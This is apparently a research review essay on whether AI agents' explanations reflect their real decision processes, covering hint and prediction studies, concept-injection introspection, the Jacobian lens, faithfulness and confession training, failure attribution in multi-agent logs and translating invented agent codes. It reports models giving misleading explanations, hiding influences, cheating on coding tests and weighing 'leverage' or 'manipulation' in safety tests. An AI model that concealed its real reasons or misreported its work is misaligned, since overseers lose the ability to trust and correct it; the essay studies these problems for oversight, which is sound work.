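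One misleading explanation concerned a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong answer, because the explanation left out the effect of the victims' sex. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

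Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong when given it. This was true of 6.4% of the explanations from Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% of those from GPT-5.2 and 15.1% of those from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. The average gain was 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

These mostly encouraging results don't necessarily conflict with the hint studies, because the two kinds of study sample different situations. The predictive test uses cases that differ in ordinary features the model is supposed to weigh, and its score is an average over all the cases. Hint studies cover only answers that changed because of something that shouldn't have mattered.

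For example, suppose a planted hint changes 4 of a model's 100 answers, and the model admits this in one of those 4 cases. It scores 25% on the hint test. Its explanations of the other 96 answers could still accurately describe how it weighs age and chest pain, and so help the predictor. The three cases where it didn't admit the hint's influence would barely affect the predictor's average.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models fall for the hints less often and leave fewer cases to examine. That is a fair criticism of using hints to rank new models. It doesn't help the manager if she suspects that Halden slipped a sentence into its bid, because an average over ordinary cases can miss that kind of influence.

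The predictive test also provides little evidence about dishonesty, because the models had no clear reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues leave open how well explanations would perform if a model tried to conceal something.

### Does the written reasoning do any work?

If B wrote out its reasoning before it placed the order, the manager could reasonably treat that text as the account, provided the reasoning led to the order. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning leads to its answer. He replaced the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o with a contradictory one, then had the agent generate the remaining steps and a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the new answer was to the old one.

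The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but only 20% of mathematics cases. In one example, Khanzadeh made the agent start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, and it still gave nearly its original answer. He concludes that much written reasoning only appears to produce the decision, which actually comes from knowledge already stored in the model.

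This conclusion is too strong. The agent rewrote all the steps after the altered one, so it could notice the false premise and correct it, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. A person who reads "Paris is in Italy" in their own notes will probably cross it out and still give the right country, but that doesn't show that their notes usually have no effect on their answers. An experiment that kept the later steps fixed, or demanded an answer immediately after the altered step, would be more informative.

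The numbers also need checking. Khanzadeh describes 500 queries but later discusses an audit of 30 reasoning traces. The rates of 92%, 96% and 20% can't all come from those 30 traces, because no division of 30 cases into three groups produces them.

The contrast with mathematics is still plausible, because a model can recall a well-known fact whatever its notes contain but may need the notes to get through a calculation. Lanham and colleagues, whom Young cites, cut reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it, and also found that its effect on the answer varied greatly by task. B's choice between three suppliers could be either kind of task, so the manager can't assume that B's reasoning produced the order just because the reasoning comes first in the log.

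Another approach is to ask the model for a change to the question that would reverse its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to judge whether a film review is positive and, in a second task, how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Each model answered, edited the text as little as possible to try to change its answer, and then judged the edited text. An edit counts as faithful if the answer changes.

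Larger models succeeded far more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The models tested had between 1 billion and a little over 70 billion parameters, and the trend can't continue indefinitely because success rates can't exceed 100%. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among the Qwen 3 models, but they found no clear trend among proprietary models.

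Success on this test doesn't require much self-knowledge. Changing "dreadful" to "delightful" in a film review will reverse almost anyone's judgement of it, including the model's own. The larger models may simply know more about what makes a review positive. The test would better separate self-knowledge from this general knowledge on inputs where a model's judgement differs from everyone else's.

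The manager should be careful about how she phrases her questions, because instructions can make a model's explanations look more human but reflect the model less. In one version of their experiment, Kalyvas and colleagues first had the model identify the main reasons for its answer and then edit those parts of the text. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages human annotators had marked as evidence, but they reversed the model's answer less often. Simply continuing the original conversation gave the best success rate in 12 of 20 settings.

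### Planting a concept and asking about it

All of these tests compare an explanation with behaviour. Researchers who want to test directly whether a model can report on its hidden states need to know what those states contain, and the simplest way is to put something there. Lindsey did this with Claude models. He recorded a model's activations as it read "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average for other words, and treated the remaining vector as the concept of dust. He then added the vector to the model's activations and asked whether it could detect an injected thought.

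This resembles what happens when B receives a vector from A, and numbers from outside enter B's processing with no words attached. If B's session were still open, the manager could ask B what it had received, and Lindsey's experiment gives some idea of how well B might answer.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing the injection before it named the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to notice one, so their successes weren't lucky guesses. Injecting the same vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

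In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied any injected thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the output, but the model did not report it, just as B might act on a warning and deny having received one. Stronger injections made models ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. When Lindsey injected random vectors at high strength, Opus 4.1 noticed something in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named had no discernible pattern, and he suspects it made them up.

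Even successful reports contained claims that nobody could verify. For example, models described a concept as intense or as standing out unnaturally, which Lindsey thinks may be embellishment. An account can therefore be right about the main point but include invented details, and a reader has no way to tell which parts are true.

In another experiment, on intentions, he inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had written it, although it made no sense there. When asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. He then repeated the experiment but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, and this time the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier hidden states to determine whether the output was its own.

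This is good evidence that such reports can draw on something real. But the model was still wrong, because Lindsey had planted both the word and the apparent intention. A latent message might accidentally plant an intention too. If A's vector gave B a preference for Halden, B might sincerely report the preference as its own. This is a conjecture, since Lindsey injected concepts taken from the model's own activations, not messages from a second agent.

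How a model is asked also affects what it reports. *Latent Introspection* describes experiments that injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked about the injected concepts, the model normally denied that anything had happened. But its middle layers contained clear signals of the injection, which weakened in the final layers before reaching the output. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

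So the manager may learn little from a denial about whether the information is there. Even with the document, the model had difficulty naming the injected concept. The researchers used nine concepts, so a perfect report would convey $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits about which one they had injected. The model's reports conveyed 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, about a third of the maximum.

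### Which hidden states a model can put into words

A model may be able to report only some kinds of internal information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for the kind it can report, using a method called the Jacobian lens. The method estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

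To build it, they calculate how a tiny change to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would change the last layer's hidden state at that position and at later ones. They average these effects over positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ gives an approximate last-layer state, which the model's usual output step turns into a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model could express in many contexts, rather than what it outputs in one.

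When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output. It also detected a bug in code the model was reading, and suspicion that some search results contained an attack.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few of these word-like representations are strongly active at a time, and that most of what the model represents lies outside them. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. Simple recall and correct grammar mostly don't need these reportable representations. In its summary, Anthropic gives the example of "France", which the model can use to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

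That could explain why Claude described addition poorly. A circuit that estimates sums as "near 92" might operate entirely outside the reportable part, so the model would have to rely on what it has read about arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't establish it.

If A's vector affected B mainly through processing that B can't report, asking B would be of little use, even immediately after the order and even if B were perfectly honest. If the warning about Northgate entered the part B can report, B could in principle describe it, but might not. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output didn't make any such deliberation explicit.

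Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is only approximate. Its basic form detects single tokens, so it can miss ideas that need several words, such as "Northgate delivers late". A list containing "late" and "supplier" would not show which supplier was late.

### Rewarding models for naming what influenced them

If models omit influences because training never rewarded them for mentioning any, a different reward might help. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

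In one example, the researchers ask a model a question about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers add a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model might instead say that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Since nothing else has changed, the word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

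Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I,\\ 0 & \text{if } M \ne I. \end{cases}$$

The hint studies count only cases in which the hint had an effect, so a model could get a perfect score by mentioning every hint, even those it didn't use. Cheah and colleagues corrected this by using equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions, so a model that always mentions the insertion earns the reward only half the time.

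The reward also avoids part of the problem in the diamond-in-the-vault example, where training could produce a human simulator because the labels came from what people believed. Here the label comes from running the model with and without the insertion, so the model gains no extra reward by guessing what a person would find convincing. But trainers have to think of an influence and be able to insert it before this kind of training can directly reward a model for naming it.

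Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a whole dataset. The correlation was close to zero before training. After training, it reached 0.664 for Llama3.1-8B on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and 0.536 on random words. The best result on question sets that the models hadn't trained on was 0.691.

For example, suppose the insertion changed the answer in 100 cases and made no difference in another 100. A model that mentions it in 83 of the first group and 17 of the second has a correlation of 0.66. This model is much better than an untrained one, but it still leaves out 17 real influences and reports 17 insertions that had no effect.

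The skill mostly didn't carry over from one kind of influence to another. The exception was Llama3.1-8B, which reached 0.178 on teachers' opinions after training only on random words. The effect didn't appear in the reverse direction or in Qwen3-8B. Even if B had learned to disclose user hints, the manager couldn't assume it would also disclose the influence of a vector from A.

In another experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models on labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned this fairly well but still failed to mention the same influences in their explanations, and often claimed that the word had made no difference. The manager may therefore get a better answer by asking B specifically about the delivery dates than by asking why it chose Halden.

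Cheah and colleagues labelled each insertion as influential or not before training, and didn't update the labels as the models changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models' decisions shifting towards the old labels. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models got worse at their tasks, and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Their check for mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so it can miss a paraphrase. The paper also reports identical scores on teachers' opinions for the yes-or-no training and the explanation training, 0.664 for one model and 0.607 for the other. That would be an odd coincidence for two different tasks, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

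OpenAI has tried a more general approach called confessions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and rewarded honesty in the confession regardless of how well the model did the task. A model that cheated on a coding test, for instance, would not lose its reward for the code by admitting it in the confession, which removes one reason to hide the cheating. The confessions reportedly had a low false-negative rate, meaning they rarely failed to disclose misbehaviour.

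*Split Personality Training* also describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes in their answers to simple questions. The models then became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. The training transferred more widely than Cheah and colleagues found, though admitting an objective is a different task from identifying which word changed an answer.

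Confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest persona in a small add-on to the network, which is switched off while the model does its ordinary tasks.

Whoever scores a confession also has to know what the model did. This is feasible if the model deleted a test or forged a result, because the evidence is in the log. It is much harder if the confession is about why the model acted, and harder still if the reason arrived in a vector the scorer can't read. In that case the scorer may reward whichever confession sounds right, and training would again reward what a human would believe.

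## Experiments on explaining an interaction from its readable log

If agent A had written to agent B in English, the log would contain A's message about Northgate, any reasoning B wrote down, and the order. The manager could give the log to an AI and ask what happened. With no unreadable vector involved, a wrong answer would mean either that the AI misread the log or that the log lacked something that mattered.

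### From a log to a narrative

The obvious method is to paste the log into a language model and ask for an explanation. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a slower method that works in stages. The logs came from agents that answered research questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. Each log covered one agent and its tools, which should be easier to explain than two agents writing to each other.

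The slower method first splits the user's request into requirements. For the timber order, one requirement might be to find each supplier's record of late deliveries. At every step, a language model judges whether the agent is acting as though it has met the requirement, and whether the log contains evidence that it has. The model must cite a specific log entry for each positive judgement, and ordinary code discards citations to missing or unsuitable entries. Another model call turns the resulting structured report into a short narrative.

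The report also labels mismatches between what B seems to know and what the log contains. If B places the order as though it knew the delivery records, but no log entry contains them, the report labels this "ungrounded". A narrative that only repeated B's confident wording would hide this problem. If a tool has returned the records and B keeps looking for them, the label is "missed external evidence".

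The model can make errors when it turns the log into a report and again when it turns the report into a narrative. To measure the first kind, Vineis and colleagues had a person write reports by hand for 32 logs. They counted how many of the person's entries each automatic report reproduced, treating an entry as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The staged method averaged 0.816 out of 1. The same language model averaged 0.061 when it had to fill in the whole report from a single prompt, and 74% of those reports scored zero.

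The researchers then had the same narrator write narratives from both kinds of report, and people rated them. For 90% of the narratives based on single-prompt reports, raters agreed at least partly that the narrative was faithful to its report. But they thought only 48% of these narratives contained the essential information about what the agent did, compared with 94% for the staged method. If the manager had checked these narratives only against the AI-written reports, she would have approved most of them without learning that the reports were poor.

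The score of 0.061 probably makes the single-prompt reports look worse than they were. Raters found 87% of the narratives based on them at least partly faithful to the original log, so a report can fail the strict count and still convey roughly what happened.

Narratives that a model wrote directly from the log, with no report in between, were less faithful. Raters thought 73% of them covered the essentials, but rejected 46% as unfaithful to the log, compared with none of the narratives from the full staged method. They were satisfied overall with 31% of the direct narratives and 97% of the staged ones. Many direct narratives were therefore plausible but wrong, even though the model had the full log.

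These ratings cover only 12 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, wrote everything. A stronger model might do much better from a single prompt.

Vineis and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the human raters. Of the direct narratives that both rated, the model rated 83% satisfactory and the people 22%. Across all three methods, the model identified only 11 of the 33 narratives that people found unsatisfactory overall. It did much better on faithfulness when it could compare each narrative with the staged report, identifying 14 of the 16 that people judged unfaithful to the log. So a model may be a reasonable judge when it can check a narrative against something reliable, but a poor one when it has to rely on an overall impression.

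Even an explanation that matches the log perfectly may not give the real cause of a decision. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had language models explain the decisions of programs that play Crafter, a survival game. An evaluator used each explanation to predict what the program would do in an altered game, and the researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

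Explanations from a plain language model scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions were right. Kim and colleagues then had the explainer split its draft into separate claims and test doubtful ones by changing the game and running the program. This raised the share of correct predictions to 46%, compared with 18% when the explainer was asked to reflect on its draft. Asking B's explainer "Are you sure?" may likewise help less than running B again on an edited message.

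### Naming the agent and the step at fault

Suppose Halden's timber arrives a month late, and the manager wants to know which agent made the mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure attribution. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that used tools to try to answer questions. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, each for a particular question. People designed the other, Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with five agents.

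The benchmark asks for the decisive error. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of events in the log, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the task failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the sequence that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted accordingly. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

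If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. For example, A might misread Halden's delivery history at step 3, and B might ignore a note at step 8 that the history is out of date. If correcting either mistake would have saved the order, the correct answer is A at step 3.

But the researchers didn't run the corrected sequences. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs and judging what would have happened. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and settled these by discussion. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with expert opinion about a cause, which is weaker than agreement with an experiment.

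Under a literal reading of the definition, the earliest mistake could also get the blame even if it was harmless. If all later steps may change until they are correct, fixing an early slip could turn failure into success even if the agents had already recovered from it. In practice, the experts chose the mistake they considered most serious, which is more sensible but also more subjective.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first error it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it thought contained the error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over trials in which GPT-4o knew the right answer to the agents' original question and trials in which it didn't.

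| Method | Agent, assembled systems | Step, assembled systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |

Overall, reading the whole log was the best method for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, with only 14.2%. On the assembled systems, even the best method for naming the step was barely better than guessing.

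Part of the difference is that a judge has more steps than agents to choose from. Magentic-One has five agents, while its logs contain up to 130 steps. A judge can also name the right agent without understanding the failure. Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent, so a judge that tended to blame it would often be right.

To name the step, the judge has to find one entry in the log and work out what it led to. It must decide before reaching the consequences if it reads one step at a time, and it may miss the entry among a hundred others if it reads everything at once. GPT-4o's accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero in the longest logs, whichever method it used.

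GPT-4o often got close, though. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, GPT-4o succeeded on 43% of Magentic-One's failures by reading the whole log. That would save the manager some reading in a log of 100 steps. It helps less in the shortest logs, which have 5 to 17 steps, because a window of 11 steps covers most or all of them.

Reasoning models didn't solve the problem at the time. OpenAI's o1 named the right step in at most 13.8% of Magentic-One's failures, and DeepSeek R1 in at most 6.9%. All of these models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the figures are better evidence of which part of the task is hard than of how well a current model would do. Vineis and colleagues report that leading models were also unreliable at diagnosing failures from logs on TRAIL, a benchmark Deshpande and colleagues published the same year.

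The manager might get more from these methods by applying them to a year's orders. Although GPT-4o was often wrong about individual failures, all three methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that was most often at fault. She could use such a result to decide which agent to repair first, but not to determine which agent caused a particular late delivery.

### Reasons that the agents wrote at the time

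An explainer can also use the reasons that agents logged when they acted. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected such reasons from six language models playing Texas Hold'em poker against one another and against five simple rule-based programs. Before each move, a model wrote one or two sentences of explanation and stated how strong its hand was, how much risk it wanted to take and what it was trying to achieve.

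The researchers used fixed rules to compare each explanation with the move and with figures from the game, such as the pot odds. They also had a language model read the game situation, the explanation and the move, then judge whether the explanation was a rationalisation. The term here covers explanations that contradict the move or the cards, give implausible reasons or omit something important. It is slightly misleading, because the players wrote their explanations before moving.

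In the opening round, when players know only their own two cards, the judge classified 31% of explanations as rationalisations. This rose to 61% after the first three shared cards appeared, then to 64% and 65% in the last two rounds. Under the fixed rules, the share also rose as the hand went on, but by less and more gradually, from 15% to 27%, 33% and then 39%. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful when decisions become more complex.

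The increase may be real, but the judge was partly measuring how well the models played poker. It was instructed to give a low score if the stated strength of the hand didn't match the computed strength. A player that sincerely overrated its hand, bet on that basis and said so would get a low score even though it gave its actual reason. Such mistakes are probably more common once there are shared cards to consider. Wang and colleagues write that the players received an estimate of their chance of winning, which should have helped, but the prompt they print includes the pot odds and no such estimate.

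The fixed rules have a similar problem. They classified the explanations for all 278 high-risk moves as rationalisations, and these make up more than half of the explanations they rejected. At least some players probably gave honest reasons for large bets. High-risk moves also rose from 9% of moves in the opening round to 17% in the last, so some of the increase may reflect bigger bets.

The judges were also the same six models that played, so they may share the players' blind spots. They agreed less with the fixed rules in the rounds after the first, and the main finding comes from those later rounds. The paper also reports identical correlations between the judges and the rules for the ordinary rules and a stricter version, but describes the second set as lower, so either the numbers or the description must be wrong.

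A poker player often chooses a move because of something about another player, just as B might have chosen Halden because of something about A. The models kept numerical profiles of their opponents, including a score for how aggressive each one was. To test whether the profiles affected play, Wang and colleagues changed the aggressiveness score and had the model decide again. The new move differed from the original in 15% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the direction of the change.

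However, the move also differed in 15% to 29% of cases when Wang and colleagues reran the decision without changing anything, so the effect is less clear than it sounds. They argue that the shifts caused by the edited profiles went in the expected direction, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with this. Qwen3-32B, for example, raised about 4 percentage points more often when its opponent's aggressiveness went up, and also when it went down. If the manager deletes A's warning and B then orders from Northgate, she should also rerun B several times with the warning in place, since B might have switched anyway.

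### When asking for reasons changes the decision

A log usually has no entry for when an agent decided to say nothing. If A noticed something odd in Halden's bid but didn't mention it, the manager would find only the messages A sent. She might therefore want her agents to record a reason every time they decide whether to speak.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied this kind of decision. Their model followed a written conversation between several people and decided at each point whether to step in, for example to correct a false statement. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, which can reason in writing before it decides or answer immediately.

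When Qwen3-8B answered immediately, it interrupted at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent. With the same weights and instructions but reasoning switched on, this fell to 23.2%. However, it also missed many more of the points where it should have spoken, 22 of 38 (57.9%) compared with 1 of 38 (2.6%). With only 38 such points, these two percentages are rough, but the difference between them is large.

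Reasoning didn't always reduce interruptions. Mendi and Bent trained another version of Qwen3-8B to decide immediately whether to interrupt, and it performed much better than the original, interrupting needlessly 27.6% of the time and missing 7.9% of opportunities. When they switched reasoning on in this version, it interrupted needlessly 62.4% of the time. GPT-5.1 also interrupted more when they prompted it to reason, at 73.2% of the wrong moments instead of 47.3%.

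So if B ordered from Halden without writing any reasoning, the manager can't safely explain the order by running B again with reasoning on and reading the new text. Even if B chooses Halden again, it may reach that choice differently the second time. If she requires written reasons from the start, she will get an explanation of the decision B actually makes, but B may make different and possibly worse decisions, since the best version of Qwen3-8B in these experiments left no written reasons.

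Mendi and Bent then tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. They trained simple classifiers to predict the decision from the model's hidden states. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 scored by a classifier using only the conversation text. After the reasoning, it scored 0.976. For the version trained to answer immediately, the score was 0.997 before the model wrote anything.

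This suggests that the reasoning model hadn't settled on a decision beforehand. But by the end of its reasoning, the model has often nearly stated its decision, and the classifier may be detecting that text. The high final score is therefore weak evidence that the reasons produced the decision.

A more direct test is to remove part of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent found that cutting it off halfway changed many decisions, and that replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Interrupting the usual format pushed the model back towards its habit of speaking at nearly every opportunity, whatever the missing text had contained, so the changes from cutting don't by themselves show that the missing half mattered. The model's decisions were closer to the originals with the first half of the real reasoning than with filler, so the content had a modest effect.

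The same problem affected an attempt to train the model to rely more on its reasons. Mendi and Bent gave it extra reward for a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed that decision. The training produced no measurable improvement in faithfulness. They suggest that a model can earn this reward by coming to depend on some reasoning text being present, without making more use of its content.

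## Translating codes that agents invented for themselves

If agents A and B had learned to communicate purely by trial and error, the log might contain the message "37" with no entry defining it. An AI would have to translate the code before it could explain the order. Most attempts to translate such codes involve small networks playing simple games, where researchers know exactly what the sender saw.

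### How a code develops

In a referential game, a sender helps a receiver pick a target from several candidates. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a version that Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The sender sees two photographs, for example of a beaver and a bayonet, knows which is the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver gets the symbol, sees the same photographs in random order, and picks one. If it picks the target, both networks earn a reward of 1.

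At first the symbols mean nothing. Suppose the sender happens to send symbol 37 for the beaver and the receiver happens to pick the beaver. The reward makes both networks slightly more likely to do the same again, and after thousands of games they use the symbols consistently. Any other symbol would have worked as well, so an outsider can't tell what 37 means from its form and has to study when the sender uses it and how the receiver reacts.

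The best-known invented language came from two Facebook bots that bargained over objects in 2017. They produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Facebook's paper *Deal or no deal* describes an ordinary training problem. The researchers had trained a model to imitate human negotiators, then rewarded it for the deals it reached. When they let both bots keep learning, the language drifted away from English, so they kept one bot fixed. News outlets reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they stopped using English, but The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) reports that nobody shut down an AI, although it attributes the bots' language to a software bug.

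### Matching a message to a phrase

Translation software usually learns from texts that exist in both languages, and no such texts exist for a code that two networks have just invented. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) found a way to translate without them. In one of the games they used, two cars that can't see each other must reach their destinations without colliding. The networks driving the cars exchange vectors of 64 numbers, which the researchers call neuralese. People also played the game, using messages of one to three words.

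Andreas and colleagues treat two messages as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Pairing the messages that an agent and a person send in the same situation wouldn't be enough, because the agent might report its coordinates where the person announces a turn.

Let $x_a$ be the speaker's situation, $x_b$ what the listener can observe, and $z$ the message. A listener who knows how the speaker uses messages can compute the probability of each situation with Bayes' rule:

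$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\,p(x_a', x_b)}.$$

This distribution $\beta$ is the belief that the message induces. The probability $p(z \mid x_a)$ comes from the agent's policy for neuralese and from a model fitted to human players' messages for English.

The distance between a neuralese message $z_r$ and a human phrase $z_h$ is then

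$$q(z_r, z_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z_r, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z_h, X_b)\big) \;\big|\; z_r, z_h\,\big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers situations in which speakers would plausibly use both the message and the phrase. The translation of $z_r$ is the phrase with the smallest $q$.

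Suppose Northgate is equally likely to be late or punctual, and A has learned two messages, 37 and 52. A sends 37 in 80% of the cases where Northgate is late and 20% of the cases where it is punctual. Otherwise it sends 52. The company also has transcripts of human buyers, who choose among three phrases. B's own observations are the same in every case, so $q$ is the divergence between two beliefs.

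| Phrase | Used if late | Used if punctual | Belief that Northgate is late | Distance from 37 | Distance from 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Northgate delivers late" | 27% | 3% | 90% | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| "Check the delivery dates" | 70% | 70% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| "Northgate is fine" | 3% | 27% | 10% | 1.36 | 0.04 |

Message 37 leaves the listener 80% confident that Northgate is late. Its distance from the first phrase is therefore $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.04$, the smallest in its column. So 37 translates as "Northgate delivers late", and 52 as "Northgate is fine".

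A more conventional method would pick the phrase people use most often in the situations where A sends the message. When A sends 37, human buyers would say "Check the delivery dates" 70% of the time and "Northgate delivers late" 22%. The conventional method would therefore translate both messages as "Check the delivery dates", although they support opposite conclusions. Matching beliefs can find the right phrase even if people rarely use it. In the driving game, it could pick out the few players who describe positions the way the agents do.

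Even the best phrase may be inexact. "Northgate delivers late" would make the manager 90% sure, but A's message justifies only 80%. The method always returns the closest phrase on its list, even if it is a poor match, so she would need to see $q$ as well as the translation.

Andreas and colleagues also considered matching messages by what they make a listener do. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to choose which lever to pull based on the shape's size. "Many" is the accurate translation of "hexagon", but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever. A translator that optimises for the right action would therefore mislead the listener about the shape. This might be acceptable if the aim were to get people and agents to work together, but the manager wants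 to know what A communicated.

Matching beliefs still limits how much reward a listener can lose by acting on the translation. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the listener always takes the action that looks best given its belief. If $q$ is at most $D$, the listener's expected reward is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ lower than it would be if it knew the original code. For message 37, the unrounded $q$ is 0.044, so the loss is at most about 0.30. This limit is loose, and the proof covers only idealised games with a single message and a single action.

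Andreas and colleagues tested the translations by having a listener guess, from a translated message, which of two situations the speaker had been in. They also used two referential games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, as reported in *Translating Neuralese*.

| Game | Random phrase | Most frequent phrase | Matching beliefs | Original message from a person |
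|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50 | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Birds | 50 | 57 | 75 | 77 |
| Driving | 50 | 45 | 57 | 77 |

Matching beliefs was the best translation method in every game. In the colour game, the listener did slightly better with translated messages than with human ones, apparently because the agents had found a better way to tell colours apart. But in the driving game, the closest of the three to a real exchange, the translations were barely more useful than guessing. An agent that knew the code could identify the speaker's situation 85% of the time, so the translations lost a lot of what the messages contained.

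The listener in the table was a simple statistical model of a person. Andreas and colleagues report that it matched human judgements 83%, 77% and 77% of the time. These figures are the same as those in the table's last column, so they may not be an independent check on how people would understand the translations.

The company would also need a record of people doing the agents' job. For the driving game, the researchers collected nearly 400 human games with more than 2,000 messages. Their list of possible translations contained only messages that people had sent more than three times. If no human buyer had ever mentioned a doctored bid, the method could not translate any message from A as a warning about one.

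### Agents that succeed without human concepts

A list of phrases is useful only if the code expresses something close to one of them. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether it did in the game with the beaver and the bayonet. For every pair of photographs, they computed how similar the two were in the sender's internal representation, in the receiver's, and in the input both agents received, which came from a network trained to recognise objects.

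After successful training, the sender's and receiver's similarity scores correlated at 0.98, so the two agents represented the photographs in almost the same way. But each agent's scores correlated at only 0.33 with those of the input. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

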